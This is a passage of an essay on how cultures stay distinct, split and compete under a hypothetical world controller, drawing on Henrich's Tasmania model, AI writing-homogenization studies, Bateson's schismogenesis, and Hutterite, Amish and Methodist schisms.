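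The groups in the model stayed different from each other because each was good at discouraging its own members from experimenting. This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants traditions to be both distinct and alive. On the coast, it would favor the elders. If the villagers let everyone invent freely, their culture could blend into that of the surrounding population, but if they suppress every invention, their tradition will stop changing. The model can't show how much suppression is enough, because its people have no reasons for what they do, whereas the reformers want a shorter initiation for reasons that they can explain and that might persuade others.

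### What isolation costs

Counting cultures does not measure their members' skills. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who had lived among Misael's people, the Machiguenga, used the case of Tasmania to propose that isolation can make a people lose skills. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and its people then had no contact with the mainland until Europeans arrived.

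According to Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools after that. Fish bones disappear from sites across the island about 3,800 years ago. The islanders later saw Europeans catch large numbers of fish but refused to eat any.

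Henrich explained the losses with a model of learning. Each learner in a population tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how widely learners' results scatter, and N is the number of people learning from one another. The first term pulls skill down and the second pushes it up. More learners mean more chances that somebody surpasses the teacher, so skill grows in a large population and decays in a small one.

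By Henrich's equation, a skill that is hard to copy, with α eight times as large as β, needs about 1,700 learners to survive. Making a simple throwing club might have α only five times as large as β and need only about 85. A drop in the number of learners can therefore ruin a people's complicated skills while their simple ones keep improving. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools vanished. He estimated that Tasmania had about 4,000 people but only about 800 learning any one craft, because men and women did different work and he left out children and the old.

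The coast also has about four thousand people, and if the controller sealed it off to protect their tradition, they could lose part of it. By this reasoning, the coast would have about 800 learners for a craft such as building seagoing boats, and a craft that needs 1,700 would decline over the generations. Boatbuilders who could visit inland yards, or fishing peoples farther along the shore, would belong to a much larger pool of learners.

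Researchers disagree about whether this happened in Tasmania. Some archaeologists think the islanders gave up fishing and warm clothing because seals, birds and grease rubbed on the skin served them better in that climate. Henrich replied that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place with similar food, used nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. They also had at least twice Tasmania's population and kept in contact with the peoples to their north. Another critic suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answered that seal bones still appear in the record after the fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on the evidence about fishing.

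*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a more serious objection, a review of the archaeology that found no general decline in Tasmanian technology. The Tasmanians lost some simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* lists other criticisms, including that some small populations have very complex tools.

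Tests of the general idea have had mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding peoples and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Comparisons of hunter-gatherers have not shown this. In a laboratory experiment described in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, people who could learn knots and other difficult tasks from five others did much better over the generations than people who learned from one. But when volunteers made paper planes, those who saw one earlier plane improved over the generations about as much as those who worked alone. Those who saw two or four did not improve, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

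*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested Henrich's model under more cautious assumptions and found that it largely held up. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less if a complex skill is defined differently, and that the existing evidence can't show which definition is right. The threshold of 1,700 is therefore only an illustration. It still seems likely that a small people with nobody else to learn from is at some risk of losing skills, and a controller planning for thousands of years would have to take a slow loss seriously.

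### Partial contact

If isolation leads to lost skills and full contact erases differences, a people might do best with partial contact. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Volunteers in groups of six tried to discover chemical compounds in a computer game. The compounds came in three levels, and players needed the products of one level to reach the next. According to *Collective minds*, some groups kept all six members in contact throughout, while others worked as three separate pairs that exchanged members twice during the game.

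Derex and Boyd reported that the partly connected groups reached higher levels and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group produced. In the fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful player early on, so all six soon worked along the same line. In the partly connected groups, the pairs followed different lines, and when a player moved to another pair, the two could combine what they had found.

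The game favored this result to some extent, because players had to combine separate lines of discovery to make the best compounds. Full contact might work better for a task with one best method. The groups were also tiny, and players did not risk losing a language when they switched pairs. But the mechanism is plausible for crafts, music and ritual, where new forms often come from people who learned in one place and moved to another.

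*Cultural selection shapes network structure* models the same trade-off among learners who choose what to learn and from whom, and reports that better connected groups became more skilled at fewer things, while poorly connected groups kept a wide range of traits that nobody did very well. The change came suddenly, at an average of about five connections per person. If real societies work at all like this, a controller that raised contact a little every year might see no effect for decades before those societies quickly lost much of their variety.

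The French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had made a similar case half a century earlier, without models. In *Race and History*, a 1952 booklet for UNESCO, he argued that no culture achieves much alone. He compared cultures to gamblers who each hope for a long winning run and do far better when they pool the results of several tables. His example was Renaissance Europe, which drew on Greek, Roman and Germanic traditions and on Arab and Chinese influences. But pooling is useful only because the partners differ, and they become more alike the longer they cooperate, so the benefit shrinks over time.

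Lévi-Strauss saw two ways societies had put off the problem: creating new differences within themselves, often through class inequality, or bringing in new partners, often by conquest and colonization. Neither is attractive, and a controller that already governed everyone would have no new partners to bring in. Lévi-Strauss thought international bodies should protect the fact of diversity itself, since no age can make its own customs last forever. On that view, the controller should care whether the coast and the inland country go on differing but not much about what the differences are, which the elders would find cold.

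He went further in *Race and Culture*, a 1971 UNESCO lecture that upset many of his hosts. He said that a people can't keep creating unless it is somewhat deaf to the values of others, and that complete communication would eventually destroy the originality of both sides. He also said that it is not wrong in itself to prefer one's own way of life and feel little attraction to another. Critics thought this excused xenophobia, but he distinguished that preference from oppressing or destroying other peoples.

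Lévi-Strauss's claim is hard to test, and a computer game played by six people doesn't confirm it. Flache and Macy's model supports part of it, because groups in the model lasted longer when members gave less weight to people unlike themselves. A limited controller could tolerate the coolness Lévi-Strauss described, because it kills nobody. An extensive controller would probably treat it as an early sign of trouble and try to replace it with friendliness. If Lévi-Strauss was right, that would make the world kinder but less inventive.

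### Languages without protection

To judge whether a controller is to blame for the loss of cultures, we need to know how fast they are disappearing without one. The best available figures are for languages. These measure only part of cultural loss, because people can lose a language and keep much else, as many Irish people have. But no one has a comparable worldwide count of rituals or crafts.

Ethnologue, the standard catalogue of the world's languages, listed a little over 7,100 languages in use in 2025 and classed more than 40 percent of them as endangered. Linguists who built the Catalogue of Endangered Languages found that the recent rate of language loss was closer to one every three months than to the often-repeated figure of one every two weeks.

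The rate of language loss is likely to rise. Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, compared 6,511 spoken languages on 51 variables covering population, law, schooling, wealth and environment. They projected that the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, to at least one language a month, and that more than 1,500 languages could disappear by 2100 without intervention. Many of these already have few or no child speakers, so much of the loss will happen because parents have already stopped passing the languages on.

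The same analysis found that contact with other languages does not in itself cause language loss. People have lived among several languages for as long as anyone knows and kept their own. Languages were at greater risk where there were more roads, which may draw people toward towns, and where people spent more years in school. These are correlations, and the jobs and governments that arrive with roads and schools could also contribute to the loss. But the pattern closely fits Misael's move to Boca Manu. Living and going to school where only Spanish was useful threatened his children's Machiguenga far more than meeting Spanish speakers did.

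The finding also shows a limit of Axelrod's model, in which villages can only replace one trait with another, so every exchange makes them more alike. A person can learn a second language and keep the first, and as long as each has its own uses, contact can go on for centuries without making the two peoples the same. The language study recommended investment in bilingual schooling and documentation, and a controller could easily afford both. It would also need to recognize that building a road to a community without providing a bilingual school is not a neutral act.

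### When everyone consults the same AI

A widely used AI model can talk with nearly everyone at once, and it shares some features with each of them because it speaks their languages. In Axelrod's model, it would be a neighbor to everyone, so neither distance nor a lack of shared features would still protect cultural differences. Researchers who added mass media to his model found that weak messages made the villages more alike, while sufficiently strong ones could increase variety. A polite assistant that only offers suggestions might therefore do more to make cultures alike than heavy-handed propaganda would.

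Experiments on writing have found a similar loss of variety on a small scale. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from an AI model. Judges rated the stories that used these ideas as more creative, but those stories were more alike. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found that ideas were also less varied when people brainstormed with a chatbot.

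The evidence closest to culture comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI system that suggested how to continue. The suggestions moved the Indian writers toward American ways of writing, even when they were describing their own customs. The Americans stood to lose much less of their own style, because the system already wrote much as they did.

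Other results point the opposite way. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people a mixture of ideas from earlier participants and from an AI model. Heavy exposure to the AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but did not make individuals' ideas more creative. The task may explain the difference, since these participants saw a few AI ideas among other examples and were not writing with an AI assistant.

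All of these experiments measured the similarity of short texts, usually after a single session, and used models that developers have since replaced. None followed a community for years or measured whether children learned a different language, kept a ritual or married differently. Writers whose stories are similar may still live very differently.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, extended Henrich's model to study the long run. They assumed that AI brings learners closer to the best person's skill, which lowers α, and makes their results more alike, which lowers β. They compared people who use AI as a complement, asking for advice but doing most of the work, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. In one comparison, the complement cut α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while the substitute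 cut both by half.

The substitute group led at first, but the complement group overtook it after 18 generations of learning because its greater variation kept producing unusually good individuals for others to copy. Henrich's equation helps show why, since halving both α and β halves the rate of change, so a people that was improving keeps improving at half the speed. Yet when individuals were free to copy whoever was doing better, substitution spread to everyone because it benefited each of them at every moment.

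Keeping groups partly separate reversed this. Zhong and colleagues divided a thousand people into three groups and let them pick up AI habits mostly from their own group. Groups that used AI as a complement then had time to pull ahead, and other groups copied them, which is a form of cultural group selection. In one run this worked when 85 percent of this learning happened within groups, but over many runs it worked reliably only above about 90 percent. The boundaries had to be fairly strong but not complete, because other groups could not have copied a sealed group.

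The result depends on several assumptions that no one has tested directly. In the model, everyone uses one general AI system whose effects never change. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has properly validated Henrich's model either, and that people using AI might learn so much faster that the loss of variation hardly matters. Each person in the model has a single number for skill, so "variance" means only that some people are better than others at the same thing. Two peoples with entirely different music but equal skill would look identical. The paper supports a worry about progress in a craft more than one about the coast becoming like the inland country, though both could easily happen if one system advised the two regions.

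Its practical advice does carry over to a controller. The researchers recommend training several specialized models on different data and keeping organizations partly separate. On the coast, the villagers would train a model on their own stories, speech and arguments, and it would make different suggestions from the one inland. This would also help with Patten's concern about who brings up the next generation, if the villagers really ran the model.

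### The controller cannot stay out of it

A controller that ends war changes how much cultures mix, so it can't leave contact alone and let people mix as much as they choose, as some political theorists would like a ruler to do. For centuries, a coastal fisherman who crossed the ridge risked his life, and that danger kept the coastal and inland peoples apart more effectively than any border law. Once the controller stops the raids, he can walk to the inland market, so contact increases even if the controller builds no roads and never considers culture.

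The controller would also make many decisions about contact between cultures without meaning to. If it ran a single translation system, everyone could talk to each other, and fewer people would have a reason to learn a neighbor's language or keep up a local one. If it checked all travelers for weapons, long journeys would become tedious and more people would stay home. Even a limited controller would have to make decisions about travel checks.

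Living variety would shrink under either complete isolation or completely open contact. A sealed coast might keep its language but slowly lose its boatbuilding. Reformers there could not learn about other initiations and would have nowhere to go if they lost the argument. The coast would be safe and easy to record, but its customs could become fixed even without a rule against changing them. With completely open contact, reformers could draw on every example in the world, but within a few generations there might be no coastal tradition left to reform.

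No study has established the right amount of contact between these extremes, and it probably differs from one part of a culture to another. Boatbuilders gain from meeting as many other builders as possible. A language needs places where people normally speak it, and the villagers could have those at home and at school while trading with the whole world. The ban on outsiders buying land would also limit contact without stopping anyone from leaving. Measures like these let a people mix in some parts of life and stay apart in others, which a single setting for the whole border can't do.

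The amount of contact should also be easy to change, since models of connected groups suggest that cultural loss can come suddenly after a long stable period. The villagers would be the best people to adjust it, because they would be the first to notice children answering their grandparents in the inland language. But they would disagree about how much contact to allow. The elders might want to close the road during the initiation, while a young couple with jobs inland would want it open every day. The controller owns the road, so it would have to settle the disagreement or find a way for the villagers to settle it.

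## How new cultures form by splitting from old ones

If the elders and the reformers never agree about the road or the initiation, the reformers could leave. Forty young families might move ten miles down the shore and hold their three-week initiation there. Both sides would then have what they wanted, and in time both villages could be successors of the old culture in Patten's sense.

A split can start because people quarrel or because a village outgrows its fields. Either way, some people must be willing to leave their homes and relatives, and they need land or money to live on afterward. Their children must also grow up apart from the children who stayed. If the reformers' children attended the old village's school and later married their classmates, the new village would still be part of the old culture, except for its ceremony.

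Hanzhi Zhang and Ruth Mace's *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (2021) describes how new groups keep some inherited customs, develop others and stay separate through distance, language, prejudice and marriage within the group. Several of these barriers work only if enough people keep them up, so a very small group has trouble staying separate. The Casiguran Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, lost much of their land and forest to settlers in the late twentieth century. A third of their women of childbearing age married outsiders and another third left to find paid work. Many men could not find wives, and most Agta communities in the area eventually disappeared. A group of forty families on the coast would face some of the same danger even if nobody took their land.

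### Growing apart by reaction

The British anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the term schismogenesis for the process in which groups define themselves against each other, each reacting to what the other does. He described it in a 1935 essay, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). In the symmetrical form, the groups respond to each other with the same behavior. If one boasts, the other boasts back, and both end up boasting more than they would have alone. In the complementary form, each group's behavior encourages the opposite behavior in the other. For example, one group's submissiveness encourages the other to be domineering, which makes the first more submissive still. Bateson thought that both forms end in hostility and breakdown unless something restrains them.

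He included contact between old and young within one community, so the idea fits the coast well. The elders might add a month to their initiation because the reformers have shortened theirs, and the reformers might put more inland words in their songs because the elders complained about the first few. After ten years the camps could be much further apart than anyone wanted at the start.

Bateson suggested several restraints on this kind of spiral. Groups that depend on each other for goods such as fish and sago have a reason to stay on good terms. A little of a different kind of behavior may also help, as when an English squire plays cricket with his villagers once a year. Two groups may also draw together in loyalty or opposition to a third party. A controller would be a third party for everyone on Earth, and the elders and reformers might well reunite in resentment of it. But Bateson warned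 that the combined groups could then enter the same kind of spiral with the outsider. He thought the dictators of his time were growing more arrogant because the people around them kept giving way.

Bateson also hoped that leaders might learn to recognize the process and stop it, but doubted that they would listen to anthropologists. A controller could recognize it early and would have the power to act. In 1935 he was mainly worried about the nations of Europe, which he called "ready to fly at each other's throats". A controller that stopped such a spiral would save many lives, but the same process can also turn one people into two without anyone dying. A limited controller would let the coastal camps drift apart, while an extensive controller would probably try to reconcile them and prevent the second people from forming.

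Bateson offered these ideas as lines of investigation and measured nothing. Later researchers have used vocabulary to measure one part of the process.

### Do languages change faster when they split?

Quentin Atkinson, Andrew Meade and colleagues, in *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts* (2008), used family trees of languages in which the length of a branch shows how many basic words speakers replaced along it. The paths from the common ancestor to present-day languages were longer when they included more splits, which would not be expected if the rate of change had nothing to do with splitting. The researchers estimated that changes at or around the time of splitting account for 31 percent of the vocabulary differences among Bantu languages, 21 percent among Indo-European languages and 9.5 percent among Austronesian languages. For the Polynesian languages, a branch of Austronesian,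 the share was about 33 percent.

Atkinson and colleagues offer two explanations for why languages change when groups split. Polynesians settled the Pacific in small groups, and a small group can easily lose or replace words by chance. People may also change their speech deliberately to set themselves apart. Noah Webster, who compiled the first major American dictionary, wanted his newly independent country to have "a system of our own, in language as well as government". Deliberate changes need some rivalry, which an extensive controller would discourage, but chance changes could still happen when a small group moved away.

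Later work has mostly supported the finding, though not its exact size. Gereon Kaiping and Nico Neureiter (2022), in *Clocks with bursts*, found that a model with bursts fitted four large language families better than models without them, and that one split produced about as much change as a hundred years of separate development. Jordan Douglas, Remco Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, put the Indo-European share at 24 percent, close to the original estimate. They point out that a sudden change may also cause a group to split. *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* suggests that grammar changes in bursts too, perhaps by as much as half, but the pattern varied greatly between families and was reversed in some.

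The main dissent comes from Eric Holman and Søren Wichmann (2016). They reproduced the 2008 result for branch lengths, but found no sign of such bursts when they measured the differences between languages automatically, across a much larger set. The share of change that comes from splitting is therefore uncertain and could be small.

Even by the highest vocabulary estimate, gradual processes account for two-thirds of the change. If nobody could split off, languages would still change, but very few new ones would form. The language trees also don't record whether groups parted peacefully or after a massacre, so they can't be used to tell how much new languages have depended on violence. Groups that split under a government strong enough to stop them from fighting can help answer that question.

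### Hutterites and Amish

Roughly 50,000 Hutterites, a Christian people who own everything in common, live in some 500 farming colonies in western Canada and the northern United States. When a colony reaches about 120 to 150 people, it has more young men than responsible jobs, and quarrels become more common. The colony prepares to split years in advance by saving money, buying land, and building houses and barns. Its leaders sort the families into two balanced groups, and in some colonies everybody packs before a draw decides which group will leave.

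In most of these divisions, the new community keeps the same faith, German dialect and schooling, so no new culture forms. But small differences can build up. The Hutterites who settled in the Dakotas in the 1870s founded three colonies, and the descendants of each now form a separate branch that has its own leaders and rules and rarely intermarries with the others.

Splitting a colony requires land, so a government can stop it without restricting the religion. In the 1940s the Canadian province of Alberta first banned land sales to Hutterites, then limited the size of their colonies and required new ones to be at least forty miles from any other. The restrictions lasted until the early 1970s. Colonies that needed to divide bought land in Saskatchewan and Montana instead. If a world controller imposed a similar rule, they would have nowhere else to buy land.

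Dissenters have a much harder time than colonies that divide by agreement. A Manitoba colony expelled some members who had joined another church. They asked for a share of its property, but in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada refused because members had agreed to own nothing individually. A community that holds all its property in common can therefore pay for an orderly split but still leave dissenters with nothing. The same would be true on the coast if the controller gave the protected land to the village as a whole and let the elders manage it.

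Amish families, who reject much modern technology, own their own farms and worship in one another's homes. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania put the Amish population at more than 400,000 in 2025, and it doubles about every twenty years. A church district has perhaps twenty to forty families, and it divides when its members no longer fit into one house. Disputes have also produced more than forty affiliations, which are groups of districts that accept one another's rules. Affiliations differ on matters such as telephones, tractors, the color of buggies, and how strictly to shun people who leave the church. The very conservative Swartzentruber Amish split from other Amish in Ohio in the 1910s over shunning.

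When an Amish district breaks up, it usually has no church building or central treasury to fight over. Each family keeps its farm and worships with those it agrees with. The affiliations then teach their children in their own schools and mostly marry among themselves, so their children grow up apart and the disagreement becomes a lasting difference. The United States government has held a monopoly of force throughout, and it has neither approved nor prevented any of these splits.

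The Amish and Hutterites are favorable cases, though, because their families are large and they can buy land from neighbors who are leaving farming. A people of four thousand whose young are moving to the city has no surplus population to found new communities. The example shows that splitting can go on for a century or more without war when a people is growing and land is for sale, but it is weaker evidence about shrinking peoples.

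### How a quarter of the Methodist churches left

The United Methodist Church, which had 30,541 congregations in the United States in 2019, recently went through a much larger split. Its members had argued for decades about homosexuality. In 2019 its lawmaking assembly, the General Conference, strengthened the bans on same-sex weddings and on "self-avowed practicing" gay clergy. Conservatives had won the vote, but Christianity Today reported that bishops and churches went on ordaining gay clergy and celebrating same-sex marriages without penalty. Many conservatives decided to leave.

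A Methodist congregation that left the denomination would normally have lost its church, even if its own members had paid for it, because congregations hold their buildings in trust for the denomination. The same 2019 conference created a temporary exit, Paragraph 2553, which let a congregation leave with its property "for reasons of conscience" connected with homosexuality if it finished the process by the end of 2023 (reprinted in the Michigan Annual Conference's *Disaffiliation Report*, 2024). Two-thirds of the members present had to vote to leave. The trustees of the annual conference, the regional body, then set the terms, and the annual conference had to approve them by a simple majority.

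By the deadline, United Methodist conferences had approved 7,631 departures, according to the Lewis Center for Church Leadership (2024), a Methodist research center in Washington. The departing churches made up a quarter of the congregations and had about 24 percent of the members, and half of these churches were in the Southeast. UM News' *Heartbreak, hope follow season of church exits* reports that conference voters turned down only eight requests. UM News' *Tracking the official disaffiliation data* gives the denomination's official count as 9,252, but that includes churches that closed for other reasons.

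A departing church had to pay its contributions to the regional conference for the year before it left and for one further year, along with its debts, its legal costs, and a share of the pensions that the conference had promised to retired clergy. In 2019 UM News estimated that the total could range from tens of thousands of dollars to more than a million. The treasurer of the South Georgia conference said that its churches together faced about $30 million in pension obligations. Spread evenly over its 586 churches, that would be about $51,000 each.

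The Michigan conference published its accounts. In 2023, 120 of its churches voted to leave and 119 managed to. They paid:

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Share of unfunded clergy pensions | 15.5 |
| Yearly contributions to the conference, before and after leaving | 2.7 |
| Release of the buildings from the trust | 2.8 |
| Old pension and health insurance debts | 0.2 |
| Total | 21.2 |

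The average payment was about $178,000 per church. Nearly three-quarters of it went toward clergy pensions, which is hard to object to because the departing churches had benefited from the clergy's work. If they had paid nothing, the churches that stayed would have had to cover all of the promised pensions. The charge for releasing buildings is more debatable. Paragraph 2553 did not require it, and the Michigan Annual Conference set it at twice a church's yearly contribution. The trustees could waive it for a church that had paid its contributions in full for three years and was joining another Methodist denomination, but not for a church that wanted to be independent.

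Elsewhere the price could be higher, with some conferences able to demand a third or even half of the value of a church's property, Christianity Today (2023) reported. A conservative leader in northern Illinois was then working with fourteen churches, only one of which had met all the requirements. He feared the others might fail because the vote would be too close or the cost too high. A congregation's ability to split therefore depended partly on its wealth and region.

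The splits were also hard on members who lost the vote. In Michigan, nearly a quarter of the departing churches voted unanimously and only 13 had majorities below 80 percent, so most were fairly united. But a church could leave even if up to a third of its voters objected. When Long's Chapel in North Carolina voted to leave, about twenty people who wanted to remain United Methodist started a new congregation, and more than ninety people came to its outdoor service on Christmas Eve.

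In January 2024 the Global Methodist Church, a conservative denomination founded in 2022, had 4,336 congregations, some of them outside the United States. Only about half of the churches leaving the United Methodist Church seemed to be joining another denomination, although the Lewis Center warned that nobody knew for sure. In May 2024 the United Methodists removed their ban on gay clergy. The two camps had separated without violence, and each could now follow its own convictions. The Duke Religion and Social Change Lab found that the remaining churches in North Carolina had become more politically diverse after the conservatives left.

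By Patten's test, however, the split has hardly produced a new culture. Children from the two kinds of church go to the same schools, watch the same programs and marry each other. An earlier Methodist split suggests that a separate church may not be enough. In 1844 about 40 percent of the members left in a dispute over slavery and formed a southern church. The two sides reunited in 1939, along with another branch, according to Baptist News Global. They had not become two peoples after 95 years of worshipping separately, whereas the Amish affiliations, which have their own schools and marry among themselves, have come much closer to doing so in a similar time.

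### Dividing property without judging doctrine

Most departing congregations followed the denomination's procedure, but some went to court. The US constitution forbids the government to take sides in religion, so a judge can't award the building by deciding which faction is more faithful to the original creed. A controller would need a very similar restriction on the coast, where awarding the old ceremonial ground to the "true" coastal people would mean choosing between two initiations.

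For a long time, judges settling church property disputes mostly accepted the decision of the denomination's highest authority. In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may instead settle such disputes by "neutral principles" of law. A Presbyterian congregation in Macon, Georgia, had voted 164 to 94 to leave its denomination, and the denomination recognized the minority as the true congregation. Under neutral principles, judges read the deeds, the congregation's charter, the state's statutes and the property clauses in the denomination's constitution, as they would for any other organization. A denomination that wants to keep its buildings can write a trust into those documents beforehand.

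The method spares judges from deciding theological questions, but its results depend on who wrote the documents. A trust clause written by a national body can defeat a congregation's claim to a church it paid for entirely. Paragraph 2553 mattered to Methodists because it released departing congregations from such a clause. Judges applying the same principles have also reached opposite results. In disputes within the Episcopal Church, California's highest court ruled for the denomination in 2009, while the Texas Supreme Court ruled for a breakaway diocese in 2020.

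Judges also have to decide who counts as the congregation. *Jones v. Wolf* let a state presume that the majority represents the congregation, as in a club or a company. The four dissenters thought this could override a church's own form of government, and counting votes is not neutral in a church that believes authority comes from bishops.

The method would have almost nothing to work with on the coast, because the villagers have no charter or deeds to the shore, and nobody can divide a song or a burial ground in proportion to votes. A controller might do better to ask the villagers to agree on terms of separation before any dispute arises, when nobody knows which side they will be on. For land, it could set a default, such as giving those who leave a share in proportion to their number. It could apply that rule without judging how long an initiation should last.

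### Splits that people fought over

The Hutterites and the Amish both descend from the Anabaptists, a radical Reformation movement that baptized adults instead of infants. In Europe, Catholic and Protestant rulers executed Anabaptists, including Jakob Hutter, the Hutterites' namesake, who was burned in 1536. Anabaptist groups in North America have since split dozens of times, and their members have mostly resolved these disputes by moving or by worshiping in a different house. The beliefs of the people who split can't fully explain why the North American splits were handled so differently from the European one.

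In sixteenth-century Europe, a split in the church was also a dispute about territory. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. A prince who converted therefore moved his territory from one church to the other, along with its monasteries, schools and courts. Neighboring princes had good reason to send troops, and in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) millions died, mostly from hunger and disease.

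Church membership was also compulsory. A child belonged to the ruler's church from baptism, and everyone paid for it, so a minority could not simply set up its own. Baptizing adults threatened this system because it made membership a choice. An Amish person who leaves her affiliation today may lose her friends and family, which is a severe penalty, but no official will take her farm or imprison her.

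These wars had causes besides religion. Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor because it feared his power more than his opponents' theology. Rulers would have fought some wars whatever their subjects believed. This supports the same conclusion, because a religious split became dangerous when armies and territory depended on the result.

A controller would remove the armies, but it could unintentionally recreate the rest of the arrangement. It might, for example, give each people a territory with a council that ran the schools, allocated the land and required everyone born there to follow the local customs. The reformers could then get their initiation only by taking over the council or leaving the territory, as minorities had to under the Peace of Augsburg. The dispute would not lead to war, but it would be far more bitter than one among the Amish.

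### A register of recognized cultures

A controller that promised to protect every culture would probably keep a list of them. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 worked like such a list, with only Catholicism and Lutheranism on it. It gave no legal protection to Calvinists, whose churches were spreading quickly at the time. They gained protection in the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which still left out Anabaptists.

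A fixed list would block new cultures even without a ban on them. If only listed peoples could hold protected land or run their own schools, the reformers down the shore would officially remain coastal villagers who did the initiation wrongly. Meanwhile, listed cultures would go on dying out, so the list would eventually become very short. Zhang and Mace cite estimates that people spoke 12,000 to 20,000 languages before farming spread, far more than today, and note that cultures now disappear much faster than new ones form.

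The controller could instead admit new peoples once they had proved that they would last. Many new groups do fail. Zhang and Mace describe a study of Islamic sects which found that those expecting the end of the world soon tended to die out sooner, although the study could not show that the belief was the cause. A waiting period of 25 years would filter out most short-lived groups. But a new group needs land and a school in its first years, and many would fail for lack of the help that they could get only by surviving. (Whether the controller should also screen new movements for danger is a separate matter.)

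An open list creates the opposite problem if recognition brings money. Suppose the controller pays every recognized people $2 million a year, because any people needs a school and an archive however small it is, plus $1,000 for each member. The four thousand villagers would receive $6 million. They could receive more by dividing on paper:

| Recognized peoples on the coast | Members of each | Total payment | Payment per person |
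|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | $6 million | $1,500 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $8 million | $2,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | $12 million | $3,000 |
| 8 | 500 | $20 million | $5,000 |

Eight hamlets that agree on every detail of the initiation could more than triple their income by claiming to be eight peoples, and each would have a reason to invent a few distinctive customs to show the inspectors. The payments would also discourage reunion, because two peoples that had settled their differences, as the northern and southern Methodists did in 1939, would lose $2 million a year by merging.

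Nigeria had four regions in 1966 and thirty-six states by 1996. The federal government distributes oil revenue to the states and splits a large part of that money equally among them, regardless of population, so a group that got its own state also got its own share. Military rulers had other reasons for dividing the country, including weakening the region that was about to secede in 1967, but the money helps explain why groups kept demanding new states.

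If the controller cut the fixed payment to what a separate school and archive cost, it would still reward false splits. Suppose that cost were $1.2 million a year. A real new people would spend the whole payment, but two hamlets that had split only on paper could go on sharing one school and keep the second payment. Paying only by the head would remove this reward, but it would leave real splits underfunded. If forty families with 200 members left over the initiation, they would receive $200,000 a year, a sixth of what their school and archive would cost.

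A better rule would fund any school that is visibly operating, whichever people it belongs to, with a supplement for small or remote ones. The reformers could then open their school in the first year without waiting for recognition, and the hamlets could not collect twice for the same classroom. Some villagers might still open a second school mainly for the supplement. If they did, their children would grow up apart from the others for as long as the money lasted, and after thirty years the two groups might really have become separate cultures.

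## How cultures compete, and how much of the competition was war

Paying for schools would help new peoples on the coast get started, but it wouldn't determine which of them lasted. Some cultures have outlasted their rivals by killing them or driving them out, and a stabilizing controller would end that. The effect on cultures depends on how much of the competition had been war, which researchers have disagreed about since the 1990s.

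Suppose the inland people have village courts that stop feuds early, and the coastal villagers have none. The courts could spread in four ways. The inland people, helped by losing fewer men to feuds, could conquer the coast and impose their own institutions there. They could raise more children to adulthood until they outnumbered the villagers. Coastal families tired of feuding could move inland and bring up their children under the courts. Or the villagers could stay at home, notice that life was much calmer inland, and set up a court of their own.

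All four are forms of cultural group selection, because the courts spread through the success of the groups that have them. (A catchy song can pass from person to person without making any group more successful, so group selection is only one part of cultural change.)

Selection of this kind works only if neighboring groups stay different. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) write in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that groups stay different because people tend to copy most of those around them and punish those who break local rules. A coastal woman who marries inland will therefore probably adopt inland customs, and her old ones won't spread there, but her genes will spread through her children. This is why selection between large groups can act on customs but hardly on genes.

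### The arithmetic of group selection

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published a general equation for selection. For groups of people it reads

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp).

Here p is the share of a group's members who have a trait, w is the factor by which the group grows in one generation, and a bar marks an average over the whole population. Δ means the change from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, p), is positive if groups with more of the trait grow faster. The last term, E(w Δp), is the average change in p within groups, with more weight on groups that grow faster.

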